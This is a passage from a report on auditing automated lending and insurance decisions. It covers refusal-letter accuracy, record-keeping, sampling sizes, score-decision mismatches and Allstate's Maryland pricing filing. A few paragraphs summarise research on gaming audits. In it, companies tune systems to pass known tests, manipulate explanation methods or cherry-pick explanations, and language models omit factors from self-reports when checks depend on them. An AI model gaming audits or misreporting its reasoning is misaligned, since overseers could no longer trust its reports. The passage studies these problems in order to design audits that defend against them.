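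They sort the refused women by the reason for refusal. For each reason, they find the woman who came closest to meeting the lender's standard and look for approved men who did no better on the same point. The procedures call such a case an overlap. Suppose the lender refused a woman because her debt payments took 41% of her income, but approved a man whose payments took 44%. Either he had some strength that made up for his higher debt payments, or the lender treated the two differently. The lender then has to explain the approval.

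The method works well where a lender applies a separate standard to each factor. It works less well with a score, because strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another. The invented lender has probably approved many men who had spent even less time in their jobs than the woman with 571 points but had smaller debts. There could be hundreds of these innocent overlaps.

The procedures therefore treat scoring separately. Examiners find out how the lender chooses the reasons it gives when it refuses someone because of a score, and compare its method with those the commentary on Regulation B accepts. They also look at low-side overrides. If the lowest-scoring man whom staff approved at the invented lender had 560 points, an examiner would ask what justified his exception and whether the same justification applied to the woman with 571.

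Examiners' file comparisons are close to a consistency audit and need no new legal authority. They test for disparate treatment, which is when a lender treats similar people differently because of sex, race or another protected characteristic. The 2026 change to Regulation B left the prohibition on disparate treatment in place. But because examiners look for differences between groups, a file comparison may never reveal that a lender sends equally inaccurate letters to men and women.

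### Mortgage data

Mortgage lending comes closest to having the data for a consistency audit in one place. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most mortgage lenders to report their applications to the government every year. Since 2018, the report has included, for each application, the credit score the lender relied on, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, the result from any automated underwriting system (software that evaluates the application and recommends an outcome), the decision, and up to four reasons for a refusal.

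Regulators can search these reports for combinations that look wrong. One is a refusal for excessive debt when the reported ratio is 28% and the same lender regularly approves people at 44%. Another is a refusal for poor credit history when the applicant's score was high and the software recommended approval. Either may have a legitimate explanation, but a computer can find such cases among millions of applications without anyone opening a file, and examiners can then pull the files for those that need explaining.

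The reports don't include the lender's cut-offs or show how much each factor moved the score, and an auditor would need both. The reasons are also very coarse. A lender chooses from nine codes, such as "employment history" and "collateral", and one of the nine is "other". A letter could name the wrong aspect of someone's credit history and still match the code.

Checking the letter against the reported reason can also fail because a lender's software may produce both. If the software looks up the wrong reason, the reported code and the letter will agree, but both will be false. Examiners check samples of the reported data against loan files, but this would catch the error only if the file contains an independent record of why the lender refused the loan.

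Outsiders can do even less, because the public version of the data omits credit scores and underwriting software's recommendations. A 2018 law also excused many small lenders from reporting credit scores and reasons for denial. The Act covers only mortgages, so nobody compiles a similar dataset for personal loans, credit cards and car loans, which many more people apply for.

### Recalculating insurance premiums

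State insurance departments have an advantage over bank examiners because they can often compare an insurer's decision with an exact figure. Most states require car and home insurers to file their rates and rating rules with the department and to charge what they have filed, whereas lenders do not file their approval cut-offs with anyone.

Insurance departments check compliance through market conduct examinations, which review how an insurer treats its customers. To check pricing, examiners draw a sample of policies, recalculate each premium from the filed rates and the customer's details, and compare the result with what the customer paid.

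Suppose a car insurer has filed a base premium of $700, a factor of 1.2 for a customer's area, 1.25 for her driving record and 1.1 for her credit tier. She should pay 700 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.1, or $1,155. If she paid $1,260, the insurer has made an error. A credit factor of 1.2 would produce that premium, so the insurer may have placed her in the next tier up. An examiner can detect the error, and probably identify its cause, without seeing the model behind the credit score.

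The filing also helps establish the neutral rate, which is the weak point in the *Safeco* test. If the filed factor for neutral credit is 1.0, the neutral premium is $1,050, and the insurer can't quietly raise it to avoid sending a notice.

Examiners accept some errors. The handbook of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, sets a benchmark error rate of 7% for claims and 10% for other matters, including pricing. Above those rates, examiners presume that the insurer breaks the rule as a general practice. States can depart from the benchmarks.

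A tolerance of 10% made sense when clerks worked out premiums by hand and made scattered mistakes. Software makes the same mistake every time the same conditions arise. If a coding error overcharges everyone in one area, and 3% of an insurer's 200,000 customers live there, the insurer overcharges 6,000 people. In a sample of 100 policies, an examiner would expect to find about three errors, well within the tolerance, but would learn more by checking whether the three had anything in common. Software repeats its mistakes in refusal letters too, so a regulator should be cautious about applying the insurance benchmarks to them.

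Recalculating premiums also doesn't check the reasons insurers give customers for their prices. An insurer can charge the filed price and still be wrong when it tells the customer which factor raised it. Examiners do review whether insurers sent the legally required notices, but it is harder to check whether those notices were accurate.

The NAIC has been testing a common set of questions for insurance regulators to ask about insurers' AI systems. It first called the set the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that twelve states joined the pilot, including California, Colorado and Florida. Some added the questions to examinations already scheduled, while others sent them as a one-off questionnaire. The questions cover topics such as a system's purpose, its data sources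 and how the insurer validated it. The NAIC expected to consider a final version at its fall meeting, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that it widened the pilot's scope in the meantime.

States use the supplement under the examination powers they already have, and it isn't a law, a certificate or a rating. Its questions mostly cover how an insurer manages its systems. An examiner could learn from the answers which model set a customer's credit tier and who tested it, but she would still have to pull policies and letters to find out whether they agree. Connecticut may go further, since Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that the state wants insurers to test their systems continually.

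### Where existing powers stop

Under existing law, an examiner can ask a supervised lender for its letters, scores and override records, compare them, and direct the lender to fix any problems she finds. An attorney general can get similar records from a company that nobody examines, as Massachusetts did, but normally only after something raises suspicion. Waiting for suspicion is a poor way to find inaccurate letters, because people who receive a plausible but false reason seldom complain.

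The invented lender, which isn't a bank, might not be examined routinely. The CFPB can examine mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size, along with larger companies in certain other markets, but personal installment lending isn't one of those markets. To examine this lender, the bureau would first have to designate it as a risk to consumers. Otherwise, only state licensing departments would examine it, and their powers and resources vary widely. According to GAO, the bureau has also said it will give low priority to companies over which states have and use "ample authority", but it did not define the phrase. The bureau has also stopped taking part in joint examinations with the states.

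A second gap is that some regulators cannot examine outside vendors. Federal bank regulators can generally examine the services a vendor performs for a bank, which could include scoring applicants or writing refusal letters. The National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, has no such power. If a credit union buys its scores from a vendor, an examiner can question only the credit union, which may not know how the vendor chose the reasons given in a refusal letter.

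Examiners routinely see confidential material, and a supervised company usually can't withhold its model from them as a trade secret. In return, examiners keep what they learn confidential. Massachusetts promised to protect Earnest's confidential information, and the CFPB never named the car lenders. Drivers whom those lenders turned down therefore have no way of knowing that the lenders had not checked whether their stated reasons were accurate.

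## Obtaining records, access to the system and a sample

A regulator with the power to examine a lender can take only the lender's records, have the lender rerun old applications, send constructed applications through the system, or apply for loans without telling the lender. These options differ in cost and in what they can prove, and an audit will often need more than one.

### Four kinds of access

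Records take the least work to audit because nobody has to touch the software. With the invented lender's logs, an auditor can compare all 9,000 scores with the decisions that followed and check whether the letter to the man who scored 640 gave the reason the employee wrote down. The weakness of records is that they come from the company under audit. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) criticizes ordinary logs because they "simply record what the institution says happened". Records also can't show what the woman with 571 points would have scored if she had been in her job longer, unless the lender logged the points for each factor.

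Statistics can fill part of that gap. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu et al., 2026) proposes a method that needs only logged inputs and outputs, and finds which facts about a person best predict what the system did. This could help an auditor decide where to look. But a fact can predict a refusal without causing it. If a lender's model more often refuses people who are new to their jobs, and those people tend to rent, renting will help predict refusals even if the model never considers it. Regulation B requires a letter to give the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so such a result can give an auditor reason to doubt a letter but can't establish whether it is accurate.

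In a replay, the lender reruns logged applications through the version of the system that first handled them, and the auditor checks whether the outputs match the originals. If the woman's application scores 571 again, the log probably contains everything the model used. If it scores 590, either the log is incomplete or the lender used the wrong version. The main drawback is that the lender must keep every retired version in working order. A replay also can't reproduce an employee's judgment or expose an error that the software makes every time. If the software gave the man with 640 points the wrong reason in March, it will give him the same reason in the replay.

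Live queries let the auditor construct applications and have the system score them, which makes counterfactual tests possible. The number of queries depends on the method. Changing each of the invented lender's four factors in turn takes four altered applications per person, or 1,200 for a sample of 300 people. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating how much each factor contributed to an output, need far more. Rawal and colleagues put the usual number at 500 queries per decision for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME, so 300 people would take 150,000 or 1.5 million. If the lender owns the model, these queries only use computer time, but a vendor may charge for each score. The lender also needs a test environment in which a query doesn't trigger a credit check or pay out a loan, and the auditor has to avoid impossible applicants, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the same job.

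Querying the system doesn't show how staff decide. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that testing human decision-makers the same way would mean gathering everyone involved and giving them sample applications, and that those people could easily misreport how they normally decide. The auditor therefore has to rely on records for the 180 people above the cut-off whom the invented lender's staff refused.

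Finally, testers can apply without telling the lender. Cen and Alur describe an online version, the "sock puppet" audit, in which a program poses as an ordinary user. Outsiders may have no alternative. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers often have to interact with a deployed system from outside, while a company's own teams may see the model and how it was trained.

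Covert applications test the service that customers get, and the lender has no chance to prepare. But the tester doesn't see the lender's score, so she can compare the letter only with her application and the decision. An invented person has no credit file, and many lenders would refuse the application for that reason alone. The regulator therefore needs volunteers with real credit histories, and it won't find thousands of them. False statements on a loan application can be a crime, so the volunteers must tell the truth or have legal authority not to.

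### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than inputs and outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so without further assumptions no finite number of queries can guarantee that a system has no faults. The results depend on which inputs they pick, and a company that knows the tests can adjust its system to pass them. Auditors who see only inputs and outputs also can't study the system's parts separately. Methods that explain a system from outside often misidentify the cause of an output, and a dishonest company can manipulate these methods.

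The paper therefore also recommends white-box access to the model's parameters and inner workings, and outside-the-box access to information about how the company built and uses the system, such as documentation, training data and deployment details.

Part of the disagreement is about terms. Casper and colleagues use "black-box access" to mean only the ability to query a system. A consistency audit also uses the cut-offs, the list of knockout rules and the override log, much of which they would presumably class as outside-the-box. These records let an auditor distinguish the effects of the knockout rules, the model and staff overrides, so the objection about hidden parts is much weaker.

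The objection about guarantees also matters less here. Casper and colleagues are largely concerned with general-purpose AI systems, where an auditor wants to know whether any input could trigger a dangerous failure. A regulator checking refusal letters wants to know how many of the letters already sent were wrong, which an auditor can estimate from a random sample. She also only has to check the explanation the lender gave, rather than work one out from outside. *XAudit* (2022), a theoretical paper, proves that an auditor who can query a model and receive explanations can test how sensitive it is to a given factor, at least for linear models, which resemble scorecards, and for decision trees.

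Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have. They argue mainly that queries test the model the company actually uses, whereas the same training data or method could have produced many different models. The same test also keeps working when the company replaces its model. They concede that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. That gap can matter legally for refusal letters, because Regulation B excuses some clerical and electronic errors if the lender shows that it had reasonable procedures to avoid them, which queries can't establish.

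Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later tested the question by experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model it could see. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Seeing the model's inner layers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for auditors large enough to use them.

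The second task was to catch a company that answers a query with the model's output for a different person. Auditors who saw only a yes or no did no better than guessing, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. Seeing all its inner layers added about another 0.11, which brought the average to about 0.69, still far from reliable.

The models in these two tasks were small and used five invented inputs, so the figures won't apply to a real lender, but they do suggest that a regulator should insist on seeing scores as well as decisions. The auditors in the experiment also had no records. A real auditor could query the system about an applicant the lender had refused and compare the answer with the score logged at the time, although this wouldn't help with a constructed applicant.

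Records alone are even less adequate when the auditor wants to check the reasons given for decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who receives decisions and explanations for a random set of people and can't choose whom to ask about. Each explanation describes how the system treats people similar to the recipient, so the auditor has to find such people in the data and see what the system decided for them. They prove that the number of cases the auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population that an explanation covers.

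The invented lender's 10,000 applications include about 100 useful cases if an explanation covers 1 applicant in 100, but probably none if it covers 1 in 100,000. In one example constructed for the paper, any reasonably accurate explanation of a system with 20 inputs covers fewer than one case in a billion.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, possibly including its parameters. But letting auditors choose the queries would already remove much of the difficulty, because they could construct the similar applicants that the data lack. The paper also accepts that some explanations can still be audited for simple tabular data, the kind a scorecard uses.

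Outside checks are weaker when a language model decides from free text than when a system decides from a loan form, where the auditor can change one number and see whether the decision changes. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) reports good results in checking whether a language model's explanation was based on the text it had read, but does not settle how to show that the cited passage caused the decision.

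Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that even an auditor with full access to the procedure that produced a company's explanations often can't tell whether the company generated several valid ones and disclosed the one that suited it. The paper recommends requiring standard, reproducible procedures instead of trying to detect the selection afterwards.

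Good records and the ability to query the scoring model should normally be enough for the three comparisons. A regulator would have grounds to ask for more if it found that a replay didn't reproduce the logged scores, suspected the lender had switched to another system during the test, or needed to know why the letters were wrong as well as how many were.

### What each record must contain

An auditor needs eight things about every application, and each missing one disables part of the audit.

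| Field | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood on the day | A replay uses later data and may give a different score |
| Model version | The auditor doesn't know which version to rerun |
| Risk score | She can't compare the score with anything |
| Knockout rules triggered | She can't tell whether a rule caused the refusal or check the reason given for it |
| Cut-off in force | She can't tell what decision the score implied |
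| Override, with its author and grounds | A deliberate exception looks like a software error |
| Decision | She can't compare the outcome with the score or the reasons |
| Reasons sent | She can't check the letter at all |

The records need to show inputs and cut-offs as they stood at the time of each decision, because later values can make a correct decision look wrong. Suppose the woman who scored 571 applies again a year later, when she has been in her job as long as the baseline applicant, and the lender overwrites the old entry with the new one. A replay of her first application now gives 593, and the auditor suspects a fault that never existed. Similarly, if the lender lowered its cut-off to 570 a month after refusing her and kept only the current value, her 571 would look like a passing score and the refusal like an error.

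The lender should keep the letter as well as the internal reason code, because a faulty template can print the wrong text for the right code.

Lenders already have some of these records. Regulation B requires them to keep applications, the information used to evaluate them and the notices sent, generally for 25 months. It doesn't mention model versions or cut-offs. Earnest's settlement covers most of the list, and Colorado's retention duty covers less.

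### How many letters to check

Sampling is for checks that take a person's time, such as reading an employee's note and judging whether the letter reflects it. A program can compare all 9,000 scores with the decisions in minutes, so that check doesn't need a sample.

The auditor should build her list from the applications rather than the letters, because a sample of letters cannot include applicants who never received one. The invented lender received 10,000 applications and approved 5,310, so it should have 4,690 refusal letters. If it hands over only 4,500, 190 people may have received no letter.

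She then has to draw the sample at random, and should do it herself. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a manual for bank examiners, also allows them to pick files by judgment, for example where they expect trouble. That is a good way to find faults, but examiners can't use it to estimate how common faults are.

Suppose the auditor draws 300 letters from a set in which a share *p* is faulty. Each letter she draws has a 1 − *p* chance of being sound, so the chance that all 300 are sound is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Her chance of drawing at least one faulty letter is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

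| Share of letters that are faulty | Faulty letters among 4,690 | Chance that 300 letters include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 235 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | about 47 | 95% |
| 0.5% | about 23 | 78% |
| 0.1% | about 5 | 26% |

(The formula assumes a very large pile of letters. Drawing 300 from only 4,690 improves the odds slightly, to about 28% in the last row.)

Finding no faulty letters in the sample therefore doesn't prove that there are none. If just under 1% of all the letters were faulty, a sample of 300 would still contain no faulty ones about one time in 20. After 300 sound letters, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%, which at this lender could still mean that about 46 people were given the wrong reason. If she finds one faulty letter, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

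The OCC manual rearranges the formula to find the sample size. For a confidence level *C* and a tolerated fault rate *p*, the examiner needs ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*) items, which comes to 299 for 95% confidence and a 1% rate. Tolerating a 5% rate reduces the number to 59, while 99% confidence at a 1% rate raises it to 459. Examiners must set *C* and *p* before they draw the sample. The formula doesn't depend on the lender's size, so about 300 letters would be enough for a bank that sends four million.

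Finding rare faults by hand takes a lot of reading. If five of the 4,690 letters were faulty, the auditor would have to read about 2,100 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A regulator that cares about errors that rare needs a program that checks every letter.

Examiners of mortgage data accept much weaker assurance. Under guidelines from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC, 2017), through which US bank regulators agree common standards, they compare a lender's reported data with its loan files. For a lender with between 501 and 100,000 entries, they draw 79 files and check 35 of them first. If every data field has at most one error in those 35, they may stop. If they go on and find four or more errors in a field across the 79, they should order the lender to correct that field throughout its data.

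If 1% of the letters were faulty, this method would continue beyond the first 35 only about one time in 20. That may be adequate for statistics, where scattered errors are tolerable, but it is poorly suited to letters because each faulty one misleads somebody about why she was refused.

### Dividing the sample

A sample of 300 drawn from all 4,690 letters would contain about 225 refusals based on the score, 64 based on a knockout rule and only 11 or 12 made by staff despite a score above the cut-off. Even if the letters for 12 staff refusals were all sound, about one in five of the 180 letters for staff refusals could still be faulty. The overall result would look reassuring mainly because the largest group was sound.

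An auditor who wants a separate answer for each stage has to sample each as a separate population. At the invented lender, that means 299 letters from the score refusals, 299 from the knockouts and all 180 from staff, a total of 778 instead of 300. All the staff letters are included because the OCC advises examiners to consider reviewing the whole group when it is smaller than the required sample. None of these samples would include the 90 people whom staff approved below the cut-off, because they received no refusal letter. The manual suggests sampling such approvals to test whether overrides follow the bank's policy.

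Model versions need the same treatment. Suppose the lender installed a new version two weeks before the end of the quarter, and it accounts for 500 of the 3,510 score refusals. A sample of 299 would include about 43 of its letters. Even if all 43 were sound, more than 6% of the new version's letters could be wrong, and mistakes are most likely in a new version. The auditor also can't infer anything about the next version or period from a result for an earlier one.

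Products with their own models or letter templates should be separate too. In one OCC example, examiners test 31 loans that came through three channels and find two exceptions, both among the five loans from the smallest channel. They can't calculate a useful rate from five loans, but they can draw a new sample from that channel alone.

An auditor who took a separate sample for every stage, product and version would soon be sampling nearly all the letters. The FFIEC lets examiners choose, based on risk, which of a lender's reporting systems to sample. An auditor of letters could do the same, starting with new versions and reasons that staff enter by hand.

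She also has to choose which factors to test for each person. If she tests only the factors named in the letter, a lender could hide a factor by leaving it out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies this problem in language models that report which factors drove their answers. When checks depend on what the model reports, it has an incentive to omit a factor. Setting aside a small part of the same budget for checks chosen without regard to the report removes that incentive. For each of the 300 applicants, the auditor could therefore test the stated reasons and one more factor picked at random from the inputs to the lender's model.

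## Comparing risk scores with decisions

To compare scores with decisions, a program works out the expected decision in each case from the knockout rules and the cut-off that applied that day. If the applicant met the condition of a knockout rule, the expected decision is a refusal. Otherwise, it depends on whether her score reached the cut-off. The program then lists every case in which the lender's recorded decision differs from the expected one.

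If a lender sends a middle band of scores to manual review, those cases have no expected decision, and the auditor should leave them out of the count. Auditors need to take similar care when a lender uses two scores. The FDIC explains that some card issuers use both their own application score and a credit bureau's score, each with its own cut-off. They approve people who pass both, refuse people who fail both, and use their discretion when someone passes only one. An auditor who knew about only one score would record many false mismatches.

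### Sorting the mismatches

The auditor first looks for an override record that names the employee and gives the grounds. If she finds one, she classes the case as an override.

The auditor reruns the remaining cases under earlier and later versions of the model and the cut-off. Suppose a lender raised its cut-off on March 1, and a batch of approvals from that week is consistent only with the old one. Part of the software was probably still using the old value, which is a version error.

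Next, the auditor looks for anything the leftover cases have in common. If the lender refused every applicant from one county who had passed the cut-off, it is probably applying a rule missing from the list it gave her. She should also search the recorded overrides for such patterns, because staff may be following a rule that nobody wrote down. The lender has to account for any cases that remain unexplained.

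At the invented lender, 270 of the 9,000 scored cases (3.0%) are mismatches. The rate is 3.3% above the cut-off and 2.5% below it. If the records were complete, all 270 would count as overrides. If records for 30 of them were missing, the auditor could confirm only 240 overrides and would have to report the other 30 mismatches as unexplained.

It is hard to say whether 3.0% is high. An old question-and-answer page on BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, repeats "word on the street" that examiners looked for discrimination when overrides exceeded 10%, but warns that this figure wasn't in the written procedures. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) listed "excessive overrides" among the problems examiners had seen and told banks to track how overrides performed, but the agency rescinded that guidance in April 2026. A total is also little help in finding what caused the mismatches.

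### Counting knockout refusals separately

The 1,000 applicants who failed a knockout rule never received a score, so the 3.0% mismatch rate excludes them. Counting them as cases where score and decision agreed would lower the rate to 2.7%, even though no decision had changed. A lender whose knockout rules refused 6,000 applicants would look more consistent still, because the same 270 mismatches would come to 1.8%.

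She could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose she has the model score the 1,000 applicants anyway, and 400 of them reach 600. Counting those 400 refusals as mismatches would bring the total to 670, even though the lender followed its own policy every time.

The auditor should instead check the refusals against the rules and also search the 5,310 approvals for people who met a rule's condition, because a check of the refusals alone would miss them. If 15 approved applicants had bankruptcies as recent as those that led to refusals, then either the rule failed or somebody waived it.

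Banks' own testing may not cover these rules. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 1997 guidance, excludes fixed-rule processes from its definition of a model. A bank could therefore follow the guidance and never test its knockout rules. At the invented lender, such rules account for more than a fifth of refusals.

### How a second threshold appears in the data

If the lender really has a single cut-off of 600, the share of applicants it approves should jump once, at 600. Suppose the auditor sorts the 5,400 applicants above the cut-off by score and loan size, and finds this:

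| Score | Loan requested | Applicants | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–619 | Up to $20,000 | 450 | 3 | 0.7% |
| 600–619 | Over $20,000 | 150 | 141 | 94% |
| 620 or more | Up to $20,000 | 3,600 | 27 | 0.8% |
| 620 or more | Over $20,000 | 1,200 | 9 | 0.8% |

There are still 180 refusals, and the rate above the cut-off is still 3.3%, but most of the refusals come from what looks like a second cut-off of 620 for larger loans. If staff were just looking more closely at borderline applicants, the refusal rate would probably fall gradually as scores rose. Instead, it drops from 94% to under 1% at 620.

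A separate cut-off for larger loans could be sensible, but the lender told the auditor it used 600. OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for bank examiners, lists signs that staff have too much discretion, and two would help her. One is frequent use of "other" or "miscellaneous" as the reason for an override. The other is a separate limit on something the model already scores, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income when both are in the score.

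The auditor found this threshold because she happened to sort by loan size. A lender's records may contain hundreds of fields, and if she tries them all, some will by chance appear to explain the refusals. She should test any pattern on applications she didn't use to find it.

### Order violations

An order violation occurs when two people apply under the same policy and the one with the better score gets the worse outcome. The same policy means the same product, model version, cut-off and knockout rules. The man whom staff refused at 640 forms an order violation with every applicant the lender approved at 639 or below.

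Counting these pairs gives large numbers. Each of the 180 people refused above the cut-off outscored all 90 people approved below it, which makes 16,200 violations. Pairs on the same side of the cut-off can add more. For example, an approval at 560 would form a violation with every refused applicant who scored between 561 and 599.

A better measure is the smallest number of decisions the lender would have to reverse to remove every violation. To find it, the auditor tries each possible cut-off, adds the refusals at or above it to the approvals below it, and takes the lowest total. For the invented lender, a cut-off of 600 gives the lowest total, 270. The auditor can calculate this without being told the cut-off, so she can use it to check the lender's account. If the lender claimed to use 600 but the lowest total came at 620, she would have good reason to doubt the claim.

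An order violation may have an innocent explanation. The man with 640 points couldn't prove his income, and perhaps someone approved at 610 could. A violation is more serious if the grounds for denying one applicant also applied to the one who was approved. The OCC has examiners look for such cases between groups, such as women and men, but a consistency audit can compare any two applicants.

### Prices and premiums

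The method also works for prices. The auditor compares the price a customer paid with the price the lender's policy sets for that customer's score. The OCC calls a price above the policy's a high-side override and a price below it a low-side override, the same terms it uses for refusals. Suppose a lender's rate table sets 14% for scores from 650 to 699 and 18% for scores from 600 to 649. A borrower with a score of 660 who pays 16% pays two percentage points too much, or about $200 a year on a balance of $10,000. If she pays 19%, there is also an order violation, because people with worse scores pay less.

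State insurance examiners already recalculate premiums from filed rates. But that check doesn't test whether the filed formula matches the insurer's estimate of risk, and the two may differ. The Markup (2020), a news organization, investigated such a case with Consumer Reports, involving a car insurance filing that Allstate made in Maryland in 2013.

Allstate was moving from an old risk model to a new one. For 92,792 policies, the filing listed three prices for six months of cover: the customer's current price, the price the new model indicated, and the price Allstate proposed to charge. Allstate used an individual factor for each customer to get from the second price to the third, and listed these factors in a 1,101-page table. The factors depended partly on models that predicted whether a customer would stay after a price change. Allstate said it wanted to avoid extreme price changes that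 might drive customers away.

The Markup dropped 70 policies it couldn't match to census data and ran a regression on the rest. An extra dollar in the customer's current price went with 94 cents more in the proposed price. An extra dollar in the price indicated by the new model went with only 12 cents more. The proposed changes fell into three groups:

| Proposed change | Policies | Details |
|---|---|---|
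| Decrease or no change | 48,700 | The new model indicated a median cut of $150.04, but Allstate proposed a median cut of $1.92 |
| Increase of up to about 5% | 42,191 | The new model indicated a median increase of 21.8% |
| Increase of 9.5% to 20% | 1,831 | Every customer was already paying at least $1,883.97 |

To find out what separated the groups, The Markup trained a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. It tested the tree on a fifth of the policies, which it had held back from training, and the tree put 99.69% of them in the right group. The main dividing line between small and large increases was a current price of about $1,884. For two 32-year-old men in the same county, the new model indicated increases of nearly 22%, but the one paying $814.48 would have had an increase of 4.8% and the one paying $2,617.42 an increase of 20%.

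About 200 customers met the conditions for a large increase but would have had an increase of only about 5%. Even if a decision tree predicts prices well, the insurer may not have used the same rule. But Allstate listed the current premium as an input to the models that predicted whether customers would stay, which makes the finding much more convincing.

The published figures contain an order violation, in which Allstate proposed to charge one customer nearly twice as much as another whose policy its model rated as much more expensive to insure. The first customer was paying $6,149.75, although the new model indicated $1,795.52. Allstate proposed to take off $5.83, leaving a price of $6,143.92. For the other customer, the 32-year-old with the higher premium, the new model indicated about $3,185 and Allstate proposed $3,139.87.

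Maryland rejected the plan as unfairly discriminatory, so no customer there paid these prices. Allstate called the reporting misleading for that reason and said its rating plans complied with state law, but it raised no specific objection to the statistics. The company's wish to avoid sudden changes is a reasonable explanation for moving slowly, but it doesn't explain why customers who already paid a lot would face steeper increases or why cuts would be so much smaller than increases.

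If Maryland had approved the filing, an examiner who recalculated the premiums would have found them all correct. The mismatch appears only when someone compares the price with the insurer's own estimate of risk, which insurers often keep confidential. The Markup found at least ten states where Allstate's current pricing included a model of this kind. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) covers a related dispute, which the parties agreed to take to mediation.

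### Mortgage lenders and automated recommendations

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compares automated underwriting recommendations with lenders' decisions on a national scale. It uses the confidential version of the federal mortgage data for 2018 and 2019, and covers nearly 9 million applications for ordinary 30-year loans that lenders had run through one of three automated underwriting systems. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, each run one of these systems, and the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, runs the third. The systems are not allowed to consider race or neighborhood.

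The software recommended against 6% of the applications, while lenders refused 10%. The two disagreed in 9% of cases. Lenders refused about 7% of the applications that the software had accepted and approved about 40% of those it had rejected. The corresponding rates at the invented lender are 3.3% and 2.5%, so its staff override recommendations far less often, especially recommendations to reject.

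These disagreements aren't necessarily errors, because the recommendation doesn't bind the lender. Bhutta and colleagues list several possible causes. A lender may apply its own stricter standards, called overlays. It may correct the applicant's data after checking her documents, or consider facts that the software ignores. Its staff may make mistakes, or they may illegally take account of race.

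Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones, a gap of about 9 percentage points. Among applicants with the same software recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points. It fell to 2 points among applicants to the same lender who also had similar credit scores, debts, down payments and other characteristics. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points after similar adjustments.

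The researchers then asked whether facts missing from the data, such as an applicant's savings, could account for the last 2 points. They measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps between Black and white applicants, and the most lenient had almost none. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that strict standards explain at least part of the gap, and that 2 points therefore overstates how much lenders treat people differently because of race. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) reach the same conclusion in the later version, published in the *Journal of Finance*.

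This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because it concerns patterns across lenders and can't establish why any one applicant was turned down. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) also used the expanded mortgage data, but studied prices as well as approvals. They found that the gaps shrank after adjustment, but considered what remained "economically meaningful".

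Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. For Black applicants in particular, they also often cited credit history or debt, although the comparison had matched people on credit scores and debt ratios. Bhutta and colleagues offer innocent explanations, such as details of a credit history that the score doesn't capture, but suggest that regulators look more closely at lenders that cite credit history or debt in such cases.

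The researchers did not have lenders' cut-offs or override records, so they had to infer overlays from statistics. An auditor at a single lender could read the overlays in the lender's policy and check whether staff applied them to every applicant.

### Whether the score is right about risk

A score is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. Of the borrowers whom a model gives a 5% chance of default, about 5% should default.

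Suppose 1,000 borrowers have a predicted risk of 5%. The lender should expect about 50 defaults, and anything from 37 to 63 could easily be chance. If 120 default, the model is understating the risk. Small groups are harder to judge. Among 40 borrowers with the same predicted risk, 5 defaults would be about the same rate as 120 in 1,000, but at least that many would default by chance about one time in 20 even if the model were calibrated.

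To test calibration, the auditor also needs to know how the lender converts points into risk. In an FDIC example, the odds of default double with every 31-point drop in score, and a bank could compress the scale so that they double with every 20-point drop. The woman who scored 571 fell 29 points short of the cut-off. Her odds of default are 1.9 times those of someone who just passes on the wider scale, and 2.7 times on the compressed one. A bank may adjust a new model's scale so that its old cut-off keeps the same meaning, but the auditor can't assume that 600 points on one version represents the same risk as 600 on another.

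Bank regulators already encourage this comparison. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it outcomes analysis and suggests that a bank consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model whose predictions are persistently wrong. A bank that follows the guidance will have results that an auditor can request.

### The missing outcomes

Lenders see repayment only for people they approve, so the invented lender will have outcomes for 5,310 applicants, only 90 of whom scored below 600. Nobody will observe how the other 3,510 applicants who scored below 600 would have repaid the same loans.

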